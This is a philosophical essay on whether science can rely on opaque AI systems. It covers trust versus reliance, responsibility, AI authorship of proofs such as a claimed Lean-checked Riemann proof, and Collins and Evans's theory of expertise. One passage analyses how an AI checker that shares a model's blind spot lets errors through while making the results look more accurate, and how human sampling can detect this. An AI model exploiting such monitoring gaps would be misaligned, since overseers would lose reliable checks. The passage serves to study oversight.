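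Burge had claimed that testimony could sometimes give a hearer a warrant that does not depend on experience. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) reports that Burge had abandoned this claim by 2011. A hearer must at least see or hear the words. Burge kept the principle that people may accept what others tell them, and only that principle matters for premise 2, since a belief can rest partly on experience and still be well supported.

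Even if we accept the principle, Burge's account weakens premise 2 less than it first seems to. He says that a hearer need not check the source, but he does not say that a hearer can gain knowledge from a source that has no grounds for the claim. The proof of the four colour theorem relied on a computation that went through all 1,834 cases, and Burge treats that computation as an extension of Appel and Haken's own reasoning. His account is therefore a stronger objection to premise 4, because if a computer can do people's reasoning for them, the grounds for a theorem can lie in what the computer did.

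### When science knows something that no scientist does

Another way to reject premise 2 starts from Hardwig's suggestion that the knower may be a community, which the philosopher Alexander Bird has developed further. As Daria Zakharova explains in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Bird thinks of science as a system that does for society roughly what a mind does for a person. For Bird, an item is scientific knowledge if it meets three conditions. One must be able to state it as a proposition. Science must have mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make its outputs likely to be true. And the item must feed into action or further inquiry. No individual has to know it at any given time, so a reviewed result that everyone has forgotten could still qualify as long as researchers can find it in a library.

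Zakharova uses this account to resolve a puzzle about AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein structures. Each of the following claims seems true, but they cannot all be:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows in the right way from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

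Any biologist can look up the predictions, so they are not opaque. But nobody can access the general principle of protein folding that the model may have learned from its data. If the predictions are scientific knowledge because they follow from that principle, the principle must be scientific knowledge too, and it is strongly opaque.

Zakharova keeps the first claim because scientists already use AlphaFold's structures much as they use measured ones. The second claim rests on cases in which a good record seems not to be enough for knowledge. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit. Someone holding one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds but doesn't know that the ticket will lose. Zakharova argues that science also wouldn't already know what a "science guru" predicted if the guru's success were unexplained, even if the guru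 had a fine record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries.

That leaves the third claim, which Zakharova rejects. The hidden principle could in theory be stated as a proposition. The model learned it from scientific data, other researchers have tested and reviewed the model's performance, and its outputs guide the search for new drugs. So the principle meets Bird's conditions. Bird does say that knowledge comes to play its part in society mainly through access by human minds. Zakharova regards this as an accident of history, true only because humans have done the science so far. If a machine could write and review a paper, and later research could build on it, the paper would contain knowledge even if no human ever read it.

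This solution works only if AlphaFold contains a principle. Zakharova grants this for the sake of argument, but allows that the model may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature. In that case, the second claim implies that the untested predictions are not scientific knowledge, however accurate they are.

The lottery example also suggests that a critic of premise 2 need not show as much as the trilemma requires. Someone who expects a one-in-a-million ticket to lose has excellent support for that belief, whether or not it counts as knowledge. A biologist's belief in a predicted structure could be well supported in the same way, but according to conclusion 5 it has no support at all.

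Many readers will object that a community knows nothing if none of its members grasps anything. Suppose a village's machines measure the river, write reports about it, review one another's reports and open the sluice gates based on them. No villager can read the reports. The fields get their water, and on Zakharova's reading all of Bird's conditions hold, but it would be odd to say that the village knows how the river behaves. Zakharova could reply that this seems odd only to people who think of knowledge as something in a person's head. That position is consistent, but it requires so little for knowledge that an automated warehouse that corrected its own stock records would count as knowing where the boxes were.

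Miller's version of community knowledge avoids this result because he requires other members of the community to have the evidence that an individual lacks. That requirement also means his version does not help anyone who wants to reject premise 2. If no human member has the evidence, the community has it only if machines can be members and can hold evidence, which is again the question premise 4 raises.

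AlphaFold's users are in a much better position than the villagers. Biologists understand what a predicted structure is and have determined many other structures by experiment. They lack only an understanding of how to get from a protein's sequence to its shape. We can reasonably say that their community knows a good deal about proteins, but it probably doesn't know whatever principle the model uses.

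### Ending in a process instead of a knower

A chain of trust might also end in a reliable process that is not a knower. Suppose a nurse reads a thermometer and tells a doctor that a patient's temperature is 39 degrees. The thermometer has no evidence about the patient, and the nurse may not know how it works. The reading is still good evidence, because thermometers of that type are accurate and people have checked that they are. According to computational reliabilism, people may likewise believe the output of an opaque computation if sound checks have shown that the computation is reliable.

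The example challenges premises 3 and 4 together. If a machine is like a human analyst, it can hold evidence, and premise 4 is false. If it is more like a thermometer, its output is evidence, and the person who reads it has that evidence. A human expert's word adds nothing to the community's evidence, which already includes the expert's data. But a machine that holds no evidence has not already contributed any, so its output gives the community new evidence if the machine is known to be reliable.

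Defenders of the argument can reply that premise 3 was about the evidence that settles the question, and a verdict is not that evidence. That is true, but premise 2 must then mean that no chain is sound unless someone has that evidence, and premise 1 does not support a claim that strong. If appeals to authority create no reasons, a chain has to end in something else. A machine's own reasoning would satisfy that requirement, and so would a process that people have good evidence to consider reliable. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, and anyone who wants to keep that premise needs a separate argument that support for a belief can come only from someone who has the evidence for it.

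## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers who study research teams argue that scientists may accept work they cannot check only if they trust the people who did it, and that scientists can trust only someone who can answer for the work. If they are right, a chain of trust cannot end with a machine that is unable to answer for its work, however accurate the machine is.

### Betrayal and disappointment

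The argument depends on a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). Someone who trusts can be betrayed, while someone who only relies can at most be disappointed. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. So people can rely on a person without trusting them, and the question is whether they can ever do more than rely on a machine.

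Whether a machine can be trusted depends partly on what trust means. Trust has a moral side in what Koskinen calls thick accounts. Baier thought that a person who trusts depends on the other's goodwill. The philosopher Karen Jones holds that when someone is counting on a trustworthy person to do something, she treats that as a reason to do it. A thermometer meets neither condition, because it has no goodwill and gives the same reading whether or not anyone is counting on it.

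Thin accounts of trust require less. On the simplest, people trust something when they rely on it because they believe it will do what they need. Philip Nickel adds that they must believe they are entitled to rely on it, a condition that a patient can still meet with a machine that analyses blood. C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that means no longer questioning something, as when a climber stops wondering whether the rope will hold. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller speak of "quasi-trust" in instruments, because users have expectations about how an instrument ought to work as well as predictions about how it will work. They agree that this is not trust in the moral sense.

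These accounts describe real attitudes, but a climber's attitude to a rope is not evidence of whether the rope is sound. Koskinen therefore separates two questions: whether people can feel trust in an object, and when a scientist is justified in relying on one. Science needs an answer to the second question, and a scientist who stopped questioning a new instrument without good reason would be doing her job badly.

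Some of the dispute about AI comes from the same ambiguity. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust AI systems that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive grounds, and Fan replies that the systems' opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Baron's position is easy to accept on a thin account of trust, since a good record is most of what thin trust requires. *Foundation models for research* (2025) reserves trust for people and the organisations they work in, so that it stays clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

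### Whether a machine gives its word

In testimony, a source offers its word. A language model's output looks like testimony, since it answers a question in plain sentences and the user often cannot check it. But many philosophers assume that AI cannot testify because it has no intentions, and Sparrow and Flenady argue that it cannot because nobody can hold a machine responsible. The concepts of testimony, intention and responsibility were all made for human speakers. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) addresses this difficulty by asking how to model AIs as testifiers.

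A recorded announcement has no intentions either, yet passengers who hear from a loudspeaker that their train leaves from platform 4 have received testimony. It comes from the railway, whose staff chose the platform and decided to announce it. Suppose the railway replaces the recording with a language model that answers passengers' questions. Nobody at the railway has considered the answer a particular passenger reads, and perhaps nobody there believes it. The railway could promise in advance to stand behind whatever the model prints, without knowing what that will be. If it makes no such promise, it is hard to see who has vouched for the answer.

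A machine's output can therefore have the form of testimony, and people can use it as they use testimony, without anyone having vouched for it. This need not make it worse evidence, since nobody vouches for a thermometer reading either. But when the output is wrong, a passenger misled by it can complain only to the people who installed the model, whereas a passenger misled by a guard can ask the guard what he was thinking and blame him if he did not bother to look.

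### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen calls the widely held position that collaborative science requires thick trust the "necessary trust view", and she finds it convincing. Scientists have to count on colleagues not to invent data, cut corners or steal ideas. Any of these would be a betrayal, so simple reliance does not seem to be enough.

Scientists who rely on one another's results also have to accept one another's value judgments, as the philosopher Torsten Wilholt has argued. A team might have 10,000 medical scans, of which 100 show a tumour. If the radiologist reports a tumour on slight evidence, she finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 900 healthy patients. If she demands stronger evidence, she finds 80 and wrongly flags 100. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour compared with sending a healthy person for a biopsy. Colleagues who use her results without looking at the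 scans trust her to have weighed those errors acceptably.

Scientists also check one another through documentation and peer review, but, as Hardwig saw, such safeguards need honest people to run them.

Koskinen's argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to assess, and science manages this dependence through thick trust.
2. Scientists may also use instruments they do not understand, because somebody else does understand them and can take responsibility for them. When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers and builders.
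3. Some AI systems are essentially opaque to human beings, including the people who develop them.
4. So there is nobody whom a scientist could reasonably trust to know everything relevant about how such a system works.
5. The system cannot take that person's place, because it cannot take responsibility for anything.
6. So scientists who use these systems depend on something they cannot assess and cannot trust, and the necessary trust view has no way to explain how that could be acceptable.

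The developers of a tumour classifier can still decide how many false alarms to accept. But they may be unable to explain why it classified one shadow as a tumour and another as harmless, or to say whether a colleague would find those grounds acceptable.

Koskinen's conclusion is about a theory of how science works. She calls AI highly useful, and does not argue that its results are generally wrong or that scientists should stop using it. Her argument applies only where an AI output is used to justify a claim. A chemist who gets an idea for a molecule from an opaque model, and then tests the molecule in the usual way, does not need to trust the model.

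### Treating the scientist and the machine as one agent

Some philosophers think that a person and a tool can form a single "extended" agent, much as a notebook can serve as part of someone's memory. If so, the machine may not have to answer for itself, because colleagues could trust the pair and the human would take responsibility for both. Koskinen considers three accounts of how people and tools combine, and thinks none of them solves the problem.

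Ronald Giere held that the Hubble space telescope, its computers and its staff produce knowledge as one system, but that only the staff are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. This fits the necessary trust view as long as someone on the staff can make sure that each part works properly. Nobody can fully do this for an opaque classifier, so it becomes what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent. Scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, although it cannot take responsibility.

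Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept extended agents, provided the human can respond if something goes wrong. A scientist would probably notice if her classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible, and she cannot inspect the classifier's process to find it.

Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor. He argues that people do not supervise their own memories, so they need not supervise a tool that really is part of their mind. This fits the use of opaque AI better, but Koskinen doubts that scientists and such systems meet Clark's other conditions. Clark expects people to take care when they adopt a tool, but no amount of care would let a scientist see how an opaque system works. Clark and David Chalmers also required that a person accept what the tool delivers more or less automatically, whereas computer scientists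 keep testing their models.

That last condition is odd here, because if scientists stopped testing their models, they would come closer to forming an extended agent with them, but their colleagues would have less reason to trust the results. Whether someone has formed an extended agent with a tool seems to have little to do with whether other people should believe the results.

Koskinen's better objection is that science does not accept what goes on in a person's head as a justification. A historian will not treat a recollection as proof, even if it feels certain. However a scientist arrived at a claim, she has to give reasons for it that other people can examine. If the only ground for the claim is that an opaque classifier produced it, she may have no such reasons to give.

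This objection is much less troubling for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody needs to know what happened inside Claude, because the proof is public and anyone can examine any line of it. The proof may be too long for anyone to understand, but that is a different problem from having no public justification.

### Taking responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen expects too much by assuming that people must fully understand how a system works internally to take full responsibility for it. He thinks they only need to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and gives reliable results, which developers can do even for an opaque model.

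His first example is parents, who are responsible for what their three-year-old does, although a child's brain is more complex than any AI system and they often have no idea why the child did it. His second is researchers, who are partly opaque to themselves, as Koskinen accepts, because nobody is aware of every assumption behind their own conclusions. If responsibility required full understanding, scientists could not take responsibility even for their own work.

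The example of the child shows less than the example of the researcher, because being liable for the harm a system does is different from being able to vouch for what it says. If a boy breaks a neighbour's window, his mother should pay for it, but her willingness to pay is not a reason to believe him when he says that the neighbour's kitchen is on fire.

Koskinen made a similar distinction in her reply, "We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science" (2024). Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her as saying that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility". Anyone who takes that kind of responsibility must be able to explain, when asked, what a set of classifications is based on and why a particular case was classified as it was. In her view, human scientists can do this,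 but the software used to explain opaque models cannot.

Peters replies that if scientists must give an accurate account of everything in their heads that led to a conclusion, they cannot do it either. If they need only give reasons that others can evaluate, opacity no longer matters and a machine may be able to do the same. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein deposits called amyloid plaques and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Software can likewise highlight the parts of a scan that most affected a model's output and report the model's training and accuracy.

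Such highlighting can be wrong, but researchers can test it by masking the highlighted parts to see whether the model does worse, or by comparing several explanation methods to see if they agree. If they find that the model uses something it should not, such as a patient's race, they can change the inputs and retrain it. Peters says this gives developers epistemic as well as moral responsibility for their models. He also denies claiming that reliability alone is enough, since he requires explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the model does. Some uncertainty will remain, so he suggests treating trust as a matter of degree.

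Peters is right that nobody can demand a complete account of a scientist's inner workings. But the radiologist's colleagues accept her explanation because they can see the plaques and know from other research that plaques are associated with Alzheimer's, not just because she is sincere. If the software highlights the same plaques, its explanation is about as good as hers. If it highlights tissue that nobody has linked to Alzheimer's, her colleagues learn what the model responded to but not whether that tissue is a sign of the disease, so they have only the model's track record to go on. This is likely to happen most often with models that outperform people, since such models may be using signs that people have missed.

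### Trusting the people who did the testing

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that a system's record can be enough to justify relying on it. Using the protein model AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, he argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability but not trust. He requires that researchers have compellingly established by empirical means that the system is reliable in the context where people want to use it, and that these evaluators themselves be trustworthy.

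Scientists sometimes treat human colleagues this way. In the 1983 charm paper, physicists judged their film scanners by a second scan rather than by the scanners' explanations of individual events, so nobody had to know how a scanner recognises charm. The basic logic is that if the second scan finds 80 of every 100 events that the first scan found, it probably finds about 80 per cent of all the events, as long as the scans miss events independently.

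Ortmann's account still depends on trusting people, though less directly, since his own condition mentions trustworthy researchers. A biologist who reads that a model is 95 per cent accurate usually cannot tell whether the evaluators tried ten sets of test cases and reported only the one with the best score. If they did, they betrayed her in Baier's sense.

Still, this step changes what the trusted person has to know. Koskinen looks for someone who understands how the system works and finds nobody, whereas Ortmann looks for someone who understands how it was tested. Many people do, and they can say which cases they tested, how they chose them and what they left out. So one can hold that science needs thick trust without holding that somebody must understand every instrument. That seems the best way to repair the necessary trust view, although a test is evidence only about the kinds of case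 it covers, and someone must still judge which errors matter most.

The repair is harder to apply if AI systems also do the testing. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* suggests that we may need different notions of trust for AI as a tool under complete human control and AI as an assistant with some autonomy. A system that designs and runs the tests of another system is much more than a simple tool.

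Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and another AI system checks them. The checker never rejects a correct prediction and catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, so 10 errors get through. Now suppose both systems were trained on the same flawed data, so the checker always accepts half of the errors. It still catches 90 per cent of the other half, so 55 errors get through. The checker is now worse, but because it reports only 45 errors instead of 90, the predictions look more accurate.

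A laboratory could find out whether the checker shares the model's blind spot by measuring a random sample of 100 predictions that passed the check. It should expect about one error if the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's, and about six if the two systems share the blind spot. People might therefore need to do only a small part of the testing, provided they choose the sample honestly and measure it carefully. If another machine takes over the sampling and measurement, the same doubt arises about that machine.

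If machines did all of the testing and people could not settle any of the sampled cases themselves, Ortmann's requirement that evaluators be trustworthy would fail unless machines could be trustworthy in the thick sense. Someone could drop the requirement and say that reliability is enough at every stage, much as Machery says that science needs only reliance. People might then have good inductive grounds for thinking that the machines were reliable, based on the years when they could still check. But nobody they could ask about what the tests had left out could also be blamed for the omission.

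### Who signs AI-produced results

In 2026 mathematicians and AI companies had to decide whose name to put on work that a machine had largely produced. "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?", published in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in November 2026, describes three practices. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, including hundreds released on October 6. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still names individual researchers, dozens of whom signed a paper in *Science* in October alongside academic colleagues.

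David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden University, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for the work, and being able to answer further questions. An author would be embarrassed by a mistake, and other people judged the author's ability by the paper. A language model can supply ideas and text, and can answer questions to some extent, but it cannot take responsibility in the way the necessary trust view requires.

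Journals' authorship rules rest on the same point. *Authorship in the AI Age*, a May 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that four physicists had already found a way around this in February 2026, when they posted a paper that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as another author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

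Whether a company can be trusted is less obvious than whether a model can, because a company can correct a paper and suffer for its mistakes. On the account in *Foundation models for research*, people can trust an organisation, though Koskinen notes that philosophers disagree about whether research groups are agents. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck defended the company signature on the proof about Erdős's unit distance problem, saying that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. That is a reasonable point about credit, but a reader with a question about one step of the proof still does not know whom to contact.

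The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) says that when mathematicians publish work done with automated techniques, responsibility for its correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", and that automated systems should not receive credit. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and thousands of people have signed it.

The demand about credit is the more controversial of the two. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration but commented that it was "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The post defends the declaration's position as a political position that does not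 follow from the concept of an author. The mathematician Tim Gowers thinks no human should get credit for OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem. Someone could agree with him and still want a human to be responsible for the paper.

Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, separates these roles. As Quanta Magazine reports, a person must take responsibility for each submission, often under the words "Contributed by", and must disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper the contributor understands. The rule allows someone to answer for a proof they only partly understand, as Peters says people can, but it also lets readers know how much that person understands.

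Disclosure works only if contributors are truthful. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, but Johannes Schmitt, a co-author of the declaration, says that some authors conceal theirs. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, but readers would still mostly have to take the author's word for it.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his website, where he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line". Experts in the field could not make sense of his outline of the argument, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Mathematicians who accept the theorem are therefore trusting, above all, the members of the Lean and Mathlib communities who ran the checks. Those people can answer for the checks, but the checks do not explain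 the proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

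## Collins and Evans on what makes someone an expert

Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a question long and systematically, but this definition leaves open what such a person can do that a well-read outsider cannot. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University answer that expertise is a real ability, which people gain by spending a long time in a group that already has it.

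### Experts without certificates

Sociologists of science had often studied how people come to be called experts, which may only become clear after a dispute is over. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) object that governments have to choose their advisers before then, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement. They therefore treat expertise as something a person can have whether or not anyone recognises it.

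Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, including some things the government's scientists didn't know, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts. By the same reasoning, they deny that scientists have any special authority outside their own specialities.

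In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) compare becoming an expert to acquiring a culture. Children learn to speak by growing up among speakers, and physicists learn their speciality through apprenticeship or something like it. Experience alone does not make someone an expert, since a person with years of experience of lying in bed in the morning can do nothing that other people couldn't do at once.

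Astrology is a harder case because drawing up a chart takes real skill, and an outsider could not pass as an astrologer among astrologers. Collins and Evans exclude astrologers from technical decisions because their skill is not continuous with that of the relevant scientists, but they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose between fields. This is a serious gap, since we can use their account to identify the skilled members of a field but need something else to show that the field's methods lead to the truth.

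### Five levels of knowing about gravitational waves

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans rank knowledge of a speciality on a five-level scale. The search for gravitational waves can illustrate all five levels, because Collins has studied the physicists involved since 1972.

The lowest level is beer-mat knowledge, a fact short enough to print on a beer mat, such as "Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time." It might help someone win a quiz, but they could do little else with it.

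Popular understanding comes from magazines and popular books. A reader at this level knows that LIGO, an American observatory, sends laser light down two long arms to detect tiny changes in their length as a gravitational wave passes. According to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, this understanding is suitable only for settled science.

Primary source knowledge comes from reading the technical literature. Someone at this level might find a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber that reports a correlation between his claimed detections of gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looks as if it might deserve a Nobel Prize. Other physicists had rejected Weber's earlier claims of detections. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that when Collins asked physicists about the 1996 paper, he found that he was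 the only one who had read it.

Interactional expertise is fluency in the spoken language of a field without the ability to practise in that field. Collins acquired it in physics by talking with physicists over coffee and meals, although he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, print part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, LIGO's director. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins said the project needed more research on noise before it built its large detectors. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the required level. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so a detector with four-kilometre arms and the same noise would be a hundred times more sensitive.

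That seemed decisive, but Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning that it reused its light to strengthen the beam. It had not, though LIGO would need to do this. Collins then asked whether power recycling could add noise. Barish said "Of course", but he considered such noise a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle. Few readers of a popular book would have thought to ask that question. But Collins was working from another physicist's argument, so the exchange is better evidence of his fluency than of his independent judgment.

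Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, as the physicists who designed and built LIGO could. Collins once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later called the attempt futile.

The largest gap on the scale is between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise, because an educated person can read journals without help but has to learn a field's spoken language from the people who use it. Most contributory experts also have interactional expertise, including in neighbouring specialities that they cannot practise. This would explain why Wagenknecht found that members of research teams partly understand one another's evidence.

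### What the circuit diagram left out

Collins first studied this gap in the early 1970s, among laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970. It was easy to tell who had succeeded, because the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained very good information about how to build one. Even so, nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that had a working laser.

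Builders with only a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. This made the lead too long, giving it too much inductance, a property that resists sudden changes in current. Collins (1974) explains in *The TEA Set* that the laser needs pulses of electricity too short for an arc to form. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and could copy it without knowing why it mattered.

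Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot write down:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, don't realise that others need it, or haven't noticed that they have it.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by taking part. An example is knowing how to ride the bicycle in traffic, where local customs decide who gives way.

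Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, reports that it treats as collective the craft knowledge that can delay the transfer of techniques between laboratories. Knowledge of the TEA laser's wire looks more relational, since anyone can now learn it from a sentence. The laser case shows that written instructions can leave out something essential, but not that anything essential is impossible to write down.

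Collins gives a better argument for that stronger claim in the 1974 paper. Pupils learning algebra must know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, but that it may stand for a different number in the next problem and that a capital *X* may mean something else. A list of such rules keeps growing until it resembles a list of every past use of *x*, and that list would not tell a pupil how to use *x* next time.

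### Seven questions and nine judges

Collins tested his interactional expertise with an imitation game, a human version of the Turing test. A gravitational wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

*Nature* reported the test in July 2006. UPI's summary of that report, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures as Collins. Other retellings make the result more dramatic. *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006) reports that seven of the nine judges chose Collins, and *Faking versus making* reports that all but one did.

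The difference matters because a large majority for Collins would suggest that his answers looked more expert than the physicist's. The real result doesn't suggest this, since two judges guessing at random would both choose Collins a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are better evidence, because their indecision suggests that his answers seemed about as good as the physicist's to people who knew the subject.

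The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious stylistic clues. The test therefore measured how well Collins could discuss the field in words, and did not show that he could do physics. It also involved only one outsider, so it could not show whether an astronomer, for example, would have done as well.

Collins addressed that last point in 2015 by asking more people eight new questions. The markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average scores.

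| Who answered | Marked by gravitational wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Each group had only one to four people. Still, the gravitational wave physicists marked the astronomers and astrophysicists in their own department only slightly higher than the social scientists. This fits the claim that scientists have little special authority outside their speciality. The markers who knew least gave everyone much the same score, so they could not have identified the experts from their answers.

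Collins also marked the answers, and thought the physicists were wrong about why one might build a detector underground. His own explanation, based on changes in air density, had been correct ten years earlier. Since then, the physicists had found that ripples in the ground mattered more, and Collins had missed the change because he was spending less time with them. Interactional expertise goes out of date without regular contact with people who do the work. In Hardwig's terms, an interactional expert can be a link in a chain of reliance, but the chain continues to those people.

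Collins and Evans also propose the bolder hypothesis that someone could in principle become so fluent through talk alone that no verbal test could distinguish them from a practitioner. In their experiments, blind people passed as sighted much better than sighted people passed as blind, presumably because blind people spend their lives among sighted speakers. But Collins and Evans concede that the hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove, partly because few people learn a field only by talking, and Collins himself also visited laboratories.

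### How physicists decide what to ignore

Collins and Evans use the term "meta-expertise" for the ability to judge experts. Everyone has some, since people have to choose between politicians and between salespeople. Some judgments take more specialised experience, as when an architect who has never laid a tile recommends a tiler's work. Outsiders can also look at credentials, track record and experience. Credentials would have excluded the sheep farmers, and Collins and Evans think experience is the best of the three guides, though it does not guarantee competence.

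Specialists also know a great deal about one another. During discussions after LIGO's first detection in 2015, Collins told a physicist that he found one argument very weird. The physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so he could not tell how seriously to take the argument.

*Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) examined this kind of judgment through a paper that claimed LIGO could never work. The paper was by a man in a university physics department, whom Collins calls "John Clapham" in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, an earlier version of the study. Clapham argued that detectors like LIGO could not register gravitational waves because their light travels through a vacuum. One physicist in the field told Collins that Clapham's paper was "professionally done".

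Collins sent it to twelve gravitational wave physicists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. Their reasons were mostly of these kinds:

- They had never heard of the journal, the author or similar papers by him. Only two knew the journal, and only one knew the author.
- The author had few achievements that they recognised.
- The paper cited mainly the author's own work and a small circle of journals.
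- Something about the style was wrong. One called the abstract "completely nutty".
- Attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date", because physicists had considered them at length and moved on.

Several also thought that experiments already contradicted the paper, but only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it immediately on purely technical grounds. His own calculations disagreed with it, though Collins points out that they relied on assumptions Clapham was disputing.

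Hardwig thought personal considerations matter mainly to laymen, because specialists can test the argument itself. These specialists could have tested Clapham's argument, but they had too much else to read. They used what they knew about people and journals to decide which arguments deserved their time. One acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. LIGO's success in 2015 suggests they were right about this paper, but we can't tell from a single case how often such judgments are right.

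Outsiders would have had trouble reaching the same verdict. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and found no obvious warning signs. Collins had not heard of the journal either, but did not know whether he should have. Collins and Thorne (2026) return to the study in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* as evidence of how much such judgments depend on tacit knowledge. They argue that language models lack access to the conversations in which experts form them.

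The same difficulty can affect public policy. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read on the internet about the dangers of the HIV drug AZT. Virtually all mainstream scientists agreed with giving such drugs to pregnant women for a short time to protect their babies, but online the members would have found what looked like a live controversy.

### Whether expertise belongs to people

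A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) objects that the book treats expertise mainly as an ability of individuals. The review also asks who counts as a contributor to a discovery, since technicians calibrate the instruments and critics press authors to change their claims.

In *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, the philosopher Duygu Uygun Tunç goes further and argues that expertise need not belong to individuals. On this view, society needs experts because it needs reliable informants, who answer questions competently, honestly and completely. One should therefore start with a question, work out what competence it requires, and then find who or what has it. That could be one scientist, a scientist together with a computer, or a whole collaboration.

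Collins and Evans would find many experts in the team that measured charm production in 1983, each able to contribute to part of the work and discuss other parts with colleagues. Uygun Tunç could treat the whole team, with its equipment, as a single expert on the result. If the bubble chamber had broken beyond repair before anyone took a measurement, the physicists would have kept their skills and could still have trained students. Collins and Evans would consider them as expert as before, but the team would have lost the competence that Uygun Tunç looks for.

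Collins and Evans also differ from Uygun Tunç over whether an expert must be honest. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel designed sophisticated experiments and then invented the data, and journals eventually retracted 59 of his papers. He seems to have had contributory expertise, because he had the skills to do the work. Tunç argues that he was not a true expert, because he was not a reliable informant.

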